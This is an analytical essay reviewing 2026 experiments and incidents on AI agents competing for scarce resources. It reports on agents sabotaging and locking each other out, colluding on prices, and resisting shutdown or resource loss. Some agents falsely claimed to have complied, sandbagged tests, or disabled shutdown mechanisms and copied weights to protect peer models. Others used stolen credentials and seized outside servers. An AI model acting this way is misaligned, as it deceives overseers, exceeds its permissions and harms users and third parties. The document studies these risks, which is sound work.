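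Whether people would fight now also depends on what they expect to keep later. In the example with two periods, people can accept peace if the AI's chance of winning will not rise above 0.6. If they expect it to reach 0.9, they do better by attacking while they are still stronger, and an AI that predicts this has a reason to attack first. Lasting human control over something the AI needs could therefore make peace more likely long before the AI is strong enough to challenge that control.

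## Experiments in which AI agents share a limited resource

The parties in Goldstein's model know that they are rivals and can make each other offers, but agents that draw on the same chips or charging points may not know how many others want to use them. Several research groups tested such situations in 2026. Their results are relevant to step 2 of the warning, in which AI systems compete for scarce inputs or divide them among themselves.

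Many of these tests resemble the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the problem, people decide independently whether to go to the bar, and they enjoy it only if it isn't too crowded. A forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet evening and stays home if they expect a crowd. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) revisits the problem with AI agents.

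### Seven agents and too few places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) applied this idea to devices that share car chargers or a hospital's wireless channel. In each round, seven agents decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them. If more agents try than it can serve, it overloads. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the resource's capacity or how many agents there are.

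Each agent consists of a small language model and a number *p* between 0 and 1, its disposition. The model sees how many agents tried in recent rounds, as a string such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. Code outside the agent adds up the probabilities of all digits that do not exceed the capacity. This sum, *f*, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The agent then tries with probability

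*p* · *f* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

Suppose the model predicts a 20 per cent chance that there will be room. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast and tries 20 per cent of the time. An agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite and tries 80 per cent of the time, while one with *p* = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast.

If there was room, agents that tried score +1 and agents that held back score −1. After an overload, the scores are reversed. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

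| Level | How the agents decide | How Johnson obtained the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each tries independently, with probability capacity ÷ 7 | calculation |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to the scores | calculation |
| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts | simulation |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt | simulation |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also join factions with similar dispositions | simulation |

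For each capacity, Johnson ran levels 3 to 5 20 times, with 500 rounds per run.

At the first level, which is the baseline, the capacity is 1 and each of the seven agents tries to use the resource with probability 1/7. The chance that nobody tries is (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent, and the chance that exactly one agent tries is 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶, or about 40 per cent. The resource therefore overloads in the remaining 26 per cent of rounds. At level 5, it overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

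The factions did not cause this. When capacity was scarce, they made overloads less common than at level 4, by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 2. Level 2 did worst, because identical agents that learn from the same scores can end up acting in unison.

With more capacity, the order reverses. By the same calculation, the baseline stays between 32 and 36 per cent for capacities of 2 to 6. At levels 4 and 5, however, overloads almost disappear once there is room for more than about 60 per cent of the agents. The curves for all five levels cross where capacity is about half the number of agents, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. The order reverses because the seven agents usually split into two factions of three and one loner. Three agents that try to use the resource at once overload it if it has two places, but they fit if it has four, even if the loner joins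 them. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should give the cars identical, cheap software, but that with five chargers it should invest in varied models that learn.

### Winning without getting anything

Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. At a capacity of 1, level-5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time. Getting access counts as a win only in a round without an overload, and at most 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so nearly all of these wins came from holding back while others overloaded the resource. In a real shortage, such an agent would get hardly any electricity despite its high score.

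The scoring even rewards congestion when there is only one place. If exactly one agent tries, it gains a point and the other six lose one each, for a total of −5. If two try, they lose a point each and the other five gain one each, for a total of +3. Agents that adapt to these scores have little reason to prevent overloads, so the 91.5 per cent figure is weak evidence about agents whose owners penalise them for causing overloads.

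The agents were also very simple. Their models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, have between 124 and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They only forecast digits and don't reason about a shared resource. Code outside the models sorted the agents into factions, and Johnson leaves open whether they would form such groups on their own. The baseline has an advantage because its agents know the capacity and the number of competitors. Johnson replies that small models are realistic for devices that must work without an internet connection. That is a fair defence for chargers and medical monitors, but not for agents that write code for days in a data centre.

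### Larger models in the same game

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), a companion study posted a month earlier, tested commercial models that could reason in words on a similar game. These agents knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent, and agents deciding by coin flip would do so in 31.25 per cent. Coin flips would also give independent players their best expected score in this setup, so the scoring does not justify the models' higher overload rates.

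A sentence describing the agents' personality made an even larger difference. In games with three agents and a capacity of 1, overloads occurred in 25 per cent of rounds when Mori and Johnson described the agents as cautious, and in 89 per cent when they described them as optimistic.

The evidence that larger models do worse is weak. Across the 43 runs, Mori and Johnson varied the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities and the method of adding randomness as well as model size, and they acknowledge that these differences may have affected the comparison. Two of their figures are also hard to reconcile if they describe the same runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to try, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents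 belong to a cluster whose average contribution was 20.6 per cent. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the newer experiments matter more.

### Why similar agents make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions tend to reach the same answer, even when they have countless options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

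Trying to predict what other agents will do doesn't prevent conflicts if they all reason alike. Suppose two identical drivers see one near parking space and one far one. Each expects the other to take the near space, so both drive to the far one. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this a "symmetry trap". In their tests, agents predicted a partner's choice with more than 90 per cent accuracy when the two had to choose the same target, but only about 30 per cent when they had to choose different ones.

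Randomness helps only up to a point. Yuan and colleagues prove that if two agents pick from eight targets with the same probabilities, their chance of colliding is at least one in eight, whatever those probabilities are. To collect all eight targets in four steps, the agents must avoid a collision at every step, and the chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

AI agents that behave alike can waste capacity as well as overload it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server could process six jobs per round and the other two. In a version where both servers worked throughout and agents could see recent traffic, groups running on GPT-6 Luna began with all 16 agents choosing the larger server. The ten whose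 jobs it rejected then all switched to the smaller one, leaving the larger one idle, and the eight still waiting all went back. This happened in all 12 groups.

In the main test, the larger server had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues fixed the earlier events so that nine jobs and one round remained. They then showed the agents a record of a successful request to the recovered server. A dispatcher could have completed eight jobs by sending seven agents to the larger server and two to the smaller. Nine agents that each chose the larger server with a probability of 74 per cent would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

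None of the five models reached that level. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to the larger, recovered server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. Choosing the larger server wasn't even in an agent's own interest when all the others chose it, because the agent had a six-in-nine chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at the smaller one.

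The waste depended on time pressure. When Ezaki and colleagues gave Luna and Haiku agents one more round, or left only six jobs waiting, the larger server could finish every job and the crowding caused no waste.

In Anthropic's job-queue test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. They could request access repeatedly but had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, or more than 20,000 requests for each accepted job. Anthropic does not give the number of jobs that the system could have accepted, so the result does not measure how much useful work the requests prevented. The agents had a reason to send so many requests, because an agent that asked once a minute would have had little chance against the others.

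### Resources that grow back

Overfishing today leaves fewer fish to reproduce, so it reduces what a fishery can supply later, whereas crowding in a queue does not reduce later capacity. Piatti and colleagues built this problem into GovSim, a simulation introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes its agents as playing fishermen who decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the results, for up to 12 months. Few of the models available in 2024 kept the fishery going. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger closed models kept the fishery going more often.

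Newer models often succeed when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a variant of the fishing simulation where five agents each need seven units of fish per round, or 35 in total. When the lake could supply 50 units a round, the community lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28, the community lasted in 20 per cent of runs, and in every run at least one agent starved or the fishery collapsed.

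Communication probably matters too. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim on a Qwen3.5 model without letting the agents talk. Ordinary agents lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds, or about three rounds. Agents that tried to predict each other did little better, at 32.2 per cent, because each expected the others to take more and so had a reason to take its share first.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fish with electricity. Each of four agents represents a customer with surplus power by day and too little at night. Even after storing its whole surplus, each customer is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, so the four together need 11 kilowatt-hours per round from a shared reserve. The agents can switch off some of their own demand, but they cannot communicate. Each is instructed to maintain its own service and warned that heavy use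 can shrink the reserve for everyone.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had groups of identical copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, using little reasoning, draw on a shared energy reserve. The reserve lasted when the most it could regain per round was at least 11 kilowatt-hours. When the researchers lowered that limit to 9.17, the agents emptied the reserve within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. To prevent this, each agent would have had to give up only about half a kilowatt-hour per round.

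Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested customers would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own supply in later rounds, so self-interest alone does not explain the failure. The agents behaved as if they were too impatient, but the experiment can't show whether they planned badly or failed to coordinate. Unlike a real battery, the simulated reserve refills fastest when it is half full, as a fish population does.

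### When thinking uses up the resource

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) makes computation the scarce resource. Five agents play for 30 rounds, and generating text uses up their "energy". Each response uses 0.015 × tokens × √size units, where tokens are fragments of text and size is the model's parameters in billions. A thousand tokens use 30 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, and those that solve the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

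When Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. The larger models wrote more and used more energy per token. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, the smaller models donated energy to revive the larger ones. One smaller model used 29 per cent of its actions to donate, and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs.

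Scarcity did not produce a general collapse. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions, the smaller models still survived all 30 rounds in the competitive version. In another version, agents could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, but only one agent did so, four times in total. Sabotage also took the agent's turn, so the agent lost a chance to earn. These results come from small models and only five runs per condition, and the "energy" is a budget for text, not electricity.

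### Which remedies worked

Most of the successful remedies gave agents a reason to act differently from one another. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, showing each agent a different random number helped two models, even without instructions for using it. The numbers had to differ within the group. When all nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents saw the same number, they completed 5.12 jobs, fewer than with no number. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, and telling it how many agents were competing made no difference either.

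| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol (Ezaki and colleagues) | jobs completed, out of 8 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| Different numbers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Ezaki and colleagues) | jobs completed, out of 8 | 5.04 | 7.25 |
| Instructions for dividing the work (Yuan and colleagues) | share of GovSim rounds survived | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Agents write their own laws, ample fish (Rehm) | runs that last 12 rounds | 72.5% | 85% |
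| Agents write their own laws, too few fish (Rehm) | runs that last 12 rounds | 20% | 25% |
| More reasoning, Gemini (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | average shortfall in the reserve | 45.5% | 10.2% |
| More reasoning, GPT (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | average shortfall in the reserve | 39.4% | 46.3% |

Clear rules worked when they covered every agent. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and all others to use the larger one. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. When the rule covered only the agents with low numbers and left the rest free to choose, it improved Haiku's results but worsened Luna's, because many of Luna's free agents also chose the smaller server.

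Yuan and colleagues gave each agent a public label and told it to work out whether the group should divide a target or approach it together. Agents that interpreted the scene the same way then arrived at the same plan, and their labels determined who did which part. The agents' similarity became an advantage because they no longer needed to predict each other.

The evidence that discussion helps agents coordinate is less clear. In the competitive version of The Energy Society, agents chose the same question 12.8 times per run when they could exchange recommendations and 21.0 times when they couldn't. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion helped. However, agents that skipped the discussion saved energy and survived longer, so more of them were choosing questions in each round. In a version with discussion where all five agents stayed active, they chose the same question 19.2 times,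 nearly as often as without discussion. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for a queue, but warns that whether this works would depend on the model and its instructions.

Mori and Johnson recommend that each agent try to use the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. This is easy to program, but Johnson's seven agents would still overload the resource in 26 to 36 per cent of rounds. A timetable that gave each agent every seventh turn would never overload it, even if it had room for only one agent at a time. An auction could also divide the resource, but timetables and auctions both require someone to know who is competing and to make the agents comply.

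### Whether people lost control

None of these experiments shows people losing control of a resource. Researchers set the capacity, wrote the code that granted access and decided when each run would end. The agents wasted what they had, but they could not permanently exclude others from it, except through the removals in Rehm's fishery. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes *competitive resource overreach*, in which many agents together ask for too much, from monopolisation, in which a few capture most of the supply. The experiments mainly demonstrate overreach, whereas the warning about losing control depends on something closer to monopolisation.

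These experiments also leave out the feedback in Hinton's and O'Sullivan's accounts, where an agent that wins more compute becomes better at winning the next contest. An agent in Johnson's experiment doesn't get a better model when it gets access, and a rich agent in The Energy Society is no cleverer than a poor one. In that simulation, the heaviest users of computation were the first to drop out.

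Rehm's fishery comes closest to step 3, in which people lose their say, because its agents voted on who could keep fishing. They often proposed removing a member to save the others, but passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named the member to be removed. In a controlled repeat with one fixed law, they approved removal 8 per cent of the time when it was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 55 per cent of the time when it would happen later and the preview named nobody. If people's food depended on such votes, the way the ballot presented a removal could decide who ate. However, no people depended on the fish in the experiment, and Rehm's software limited what the laws could change.

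Congestion could still harm people. In Johnson's hospital example, an overloaded wireless channel delays an alert about a patient. The hospital would then lose some control in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though no AI had gained any. As long as staff could disconnect the devices, this loss would probably count as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. In the electricity simulation, agents turned to the public grid for whatever the empty reserve couldn't supply. These purchases averaged between 17 and 40 kilowatt-hours per run at the highest scarcity. During a regional shortage, the agents would be competing with everyone else who needed electricity from the grid.

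The choice of remedy may affect human control more than the congestion itself does. If a human operator writes the timetable, people still have a say in who gets the resource. Mori and Johnson suggest that language models could set the probabilities and priority classes while simpler programs apply them, which would let AI decide part of the allocation.

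## Experiments in which AI agents come into conflict

The agents that overloaded chargers and emptied fisheries mostly interfered with each other by accident. In August 2026, Anthropic published a harsher test, in which three agents had instructions they could not all carry out and enough access to stop each other.

### Three agents and one program

Each run used three agents, all copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a program written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to convert the program to the programming language Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

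All the models soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and disguised their own software so that the others would not remove it. Some of the code they released could copy itself. In one run, Claude Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It had apparently not ruled out that its rivals were people, so it might have treated a human programmer on the same machine the same way.

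Anthropic sorts the runs into four groups: those settled by *force*, where one agent locks the others out; by *passivity*, where all but one give up; by *truce*, where all three agree on how to end the conflict; and those that never settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful cases, agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to intervene.

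The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic counts some runs as truces even though one agent first won by force and then restored the others' access. This happened in runs with both Mythos models. If the program had scheduled operations in a hospital, an hour's lockout could have done harm even if the agents later reached an agreement. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and can take forceful action more quickly.

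### The contest

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how the program performed in each language and let the winner keep it. The Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and stopped following their users' instructions.

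The program was a resource that only one user could have in the language they wanted. The agents picked that user by a rule they had chosen themselves, without asking any of the users. The stakes were tiny, but this is a direct case of AI systems dividing a resource among themselves (step 2 of the warning), and the users lost their say over the division during the run (step 3).

Two of the three users were bound to be disappointed whoever decided, but the contest also took the decision away from them. A manager might have chosen Go because the company's programmers know it, or left the program in Python, and a performance test doesn't account for either possibility. Still, the contest did less damage than sabotage, and the losers kept a promise that nobody enforced, which rivals in the bargaining model find hard to do.

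*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about the study, argues that agents should not be able to renegotiate certain rules. Before several agents share a system, its operators should settle who can change the goals, who can stop the work and who approves the result. Giving one agent a title does not settle these questions. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of agents built a computer game, and appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, which the blog post attributes to that agent's lack of power to cancel work or control a budget.

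Developers could also train agents to hold more firmly to their users' instructions, but this could go too far. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that agents should stay focused on their assigned goal rather than a group's, but not pursue it so eagerly that they take extreme action or resist correction. A Go agent that refused to concede after losing the contest would have been more loyal to its user, but it might also have gone back to sabotage. An agent that stops to ask a person avoids both abandoning its user's goal and pursuing it too aggressively, as long as someone is there to answer.

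### Researchers set up the clash

Anthropic assigned the incompatible tasks and gave the agents enough access to lock each other out. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) quotes Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, calling conflict "a foreseeable outcome" of competing objectives and the means to act on them. According to the blog post, both conditions rarely hold at once in normal use, so the 98 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often agents come into conflict or resolve it outside the laboratory.

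This objection is correct. How often agents lock each other out in practice depends on how often they get into such clashes and how those clashes end. Suppose one job in 100,000 leads to a clash and 30 per cent of clashes end in a lockout. That makes three lockouts per million jobs, or 30 a day if agents do ten million jobs a day. The experiment measures only how clashes end, for one task and one company's models. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but it describes no cases and gives no counts. Recorded incidents are better evidence of how often agents get into such clashes.

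The objection applies less to the contest because, although the researchers created the clash, Anthropic describes the contest as the agents' own proposal. This shows that a model can settle a dispute this way without anyone suggesting it, but "several" runs out of 120 is too vague a count to establish how readily it does so.

### Sellers that stop competing

Agents can also harm people by cooperating too well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a *Bertrand* game. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to 10.

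Undercutting is unattractive if the other sellers will respond. Suppose four sellers charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, each making a profit of 5 per customer, or 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns 499 per round until the others cut their prices too. If their cuts end everyone's profits after one round, the seller would have earned more by staying at 15 for four more rounds, for a total of 500.

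When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they could not communicate directly, they watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Competition also drives identical sellers to the same price, so matching prices alone do not prove collusion. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price stayed above 10, which Anthropic does not report for the version without communication.

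Bidders can collude, just as sellers can. The auctions that Tomašev and colleagues propose for sharing compute would work badly if agents agreed to take turns bidding low, and banning private messages might not stop them.

Training seems to have a large effect on how AI agents behave when they compete. Anderson describes Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training meant to help the models withstand hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Trying to make agents hard to cheat may therefore also make them ruthless competitors.

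Copies of one model don't reliably cooperate either. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

### Agents that run out of energy

In an older group of experiments, agents could run out of something they needed to keep going, unlike the agents in the turf war and the pricing game. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where every move used energy and an agent without energy died. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it had. The instructions described these rules but didn't tell agents to survive.

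In the most extreme version, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no source of energy anywhere. Staying still used one unit per step and moving used two. Masumori and Ikegami also tried adding one sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
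| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0% | 0–17% |

The last column gives the rates without the extra sentence. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Some 2025 models would kill a rival in a simulation, but there are too few results to establish how often or why.

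Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned, which they interpret as self-preservation overriding the task. The models that always obeyed advanced about seven steps through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died on the way. An agent that turned back may instead have worked out that it couldn't bring back the treasure if it died.

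In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) simulated a situation closer to AI systems taking electricity from people. Four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. The researchers told them that this grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was "a major ethical violation".

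Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce, taking 313 units when the group needed only 52 to survive. Even when the agents started with enough power to survive, they used the grid an average of 19.7 times, so scarcity made the behaviour worse but didn't cause all of it. They almost never gave each other power, although equal shares of the battery would have kept all four alive in the hardest version.

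Mohammadi and Yavari changed this behaviour with text alone. After each use of the grid, they showed the agent a message saying that it felt guilty, and Qwen's average fell from 31.3 to 6.9. When they gave it similar moral directions in advance, the average fell only to 20.8, partly because agents planned to take the power first and make amends later. The instructions told the agents that their goal was to survive, so the experiment tests whether a model will break a rule for an assigned goal, not whether it has a wish to live.

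Prompt wording is a problem in later work too. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks models to choose between following the law and preserving themselves, then asks separately for the thoughts they would show users and the "true inner thoughts" they would hide. This wording encourages two different answers, so a difference between them may only reflect the prompt.

### Asked to give up compute

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models and examined what the agents did as well as what they wrote. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person lets an agent handle a decision about itself, such as accepting a shutdown, handing work to a replacement or reporting its own mistake. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Agents did this in 26.4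 per cent of 6,944 episodes. Rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The rate was highest, at 69 per cent, for decisions in which the agent had to give up access or compute. All 15 models resisted at least some of these requests, and for 13 of them this type of decision had the highest or joint highest rate. This is some of the most direct evidence for step 1 of the warning, that AI systems seek scarce inputs, though it concerns keeping resources rather than acquiring more. It also comes from few scenarios, since the main set has only 46 for all nine types of decision.

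The agents rarely refused outright when they had to carry out the step themselves. In 35 per cent of all cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken it. An operator who read only the conversation would have thought that the agent had complied.

Agents seem to have mixed reasons for resisting. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. But agents resisted a cost cut more often when it threatened an ordinary software tool (64 per cent of episodes) than when it threatened the agent itself (51 per cent). A coding agent resisted deleting its own memory in 10 per cent of episodes normally, but in 54 per cent when that memory held the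 only copy of a clinic's notes. Much of this looks like protecting the means to do a job, as the argument from instrumental goals predicts.

Some of this delay may be reasonable, since handing the decision back to the person was the good outcome in the turf war. Zhang and colleagues count doing so as delay because the person had delegated the decision, and it accounts for 43 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases.

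### Models that protect other models

Agents might also resist human decisions on each other's behalf. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which one AI model had to grade another or manage the server that held the other's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the task honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the first model to prevent this, but all seven models tested sometimes did. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the other model had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and asked for an appeals process.

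Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1 per cent when it had none.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that models favour peers, and favour good partners more, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash, the model that produced the 99.7 per cent result, differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they ran that model again, perhaps because Google had changed it. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade, models protected the human about as much as the AI.

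That result and the turf war, in which copies of the same model attacked each other, both count strongly against the idea that AI systems side with each other against people. The behaviour is still a problem for anyone who relies on AI to supervise AI. A monitoring agent that has to report others for taking too much compute might be lenient with a reliable partner, especially if a bad report means deletion. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family, while Zhang and colleagues recommend activity logs that agents can't alter.

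Critics cited in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* suggest that the models may have recognised a simulation and adjusted their behaviour. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply a motive. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind had earlier found that self-protective scheming almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, but the Berkeley and Santa Cruz prompts did not stress it.

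Zhang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that test recognition is the main cause of the agents' resistance. Two of the three models whose reasoning the team saved identified almost every episode as a test and still resisted, and in one comparison, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent. The agents might still behave differently in real use, because a model that recognises the scenario as a story about a threatened AI may play the part. But an agent playing a part can do real damage if its tools control real systems. When the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers ran their fictional scenarios in two software packages that companies use to build working agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's weights.

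## Recorded cases of AI agents taking resources without permission

Companies and researchers have also caught agents taking compute, data and access without permission in cases where nobody had set up a conflict first. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, calls such behaviour *overreach*, a category that includes "acquiring or using resources it was not meant to". Whether a case supports step 1 of the warning, that AI systems seek scarce inputs, depends on why the agent took the resource. It may have done so to finish an assigned task, because its set-up was faulty, or to keep itself running.

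| When | Agent | What it took | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published December 2025 | ROME, from Alibaba-affiliated researchers | chips for mining cryptocurrency | unclear |
| One in January 2026, three disclosed in July | four Claude models | data and access on outside systems | task |
| February 2026 | six assistants in a live test | uncontrolled amounts of computing | fault |
| May to July 2026 | OpenAI research models | internet access, storage, control of servers | mostly task |
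| Around June 2026 | OpenAI agents | space on a German wiki | mostly task |
| 20 September 2026 | an OpenAI model in training | internet access, use of a chatbot | task |
| Published October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | use of AI models outside its budget | task |

### Six cents of compute

*RSIGym* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents try to improve a weaker model, usually with $500 per run to spend on training and testing it. The researchers paid for the agents' own thinking from a separate account. Soon after one run began, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for that account and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each request and found no change. A monitoring agent reported this to the researchers, who stopped the run after 15 successful requests, which cost about $0.06 in total.

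The agent took compute, apparently to do its job better without drawing on its budget. But the same experiments give little sign of a general tendency to acquire compute. In the main comparison, six models each had $2,500 to spend across five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 spent the most, at 83 per cent of its budget, while GPT-6 Sol spent 6.5 per cent and stopped early although no time limit forced it to. When the researchers doubled the budget for four further runs, none of them used it up either.

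### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), involved hundreds of agents. These research models were supposed to work separately and offline, each in its own virtual computer. From May 2026, agents left notes for each other in an internal software store, which they later used to reach the internet. On 4 July they overloaded the store and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing the models' hacking abilities, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

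Over the next few days, agents found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took control of some of its servers. Other agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the break-in to its own agents the next day. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant that was.

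The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Gallow's milk-delivering AI has little use for extra resources because its job soon ends. An agent that keeps trying to solve an impossible task never finishes, so it always has a reason to look for more. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating but wrongly expected the grader to reject it, and their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

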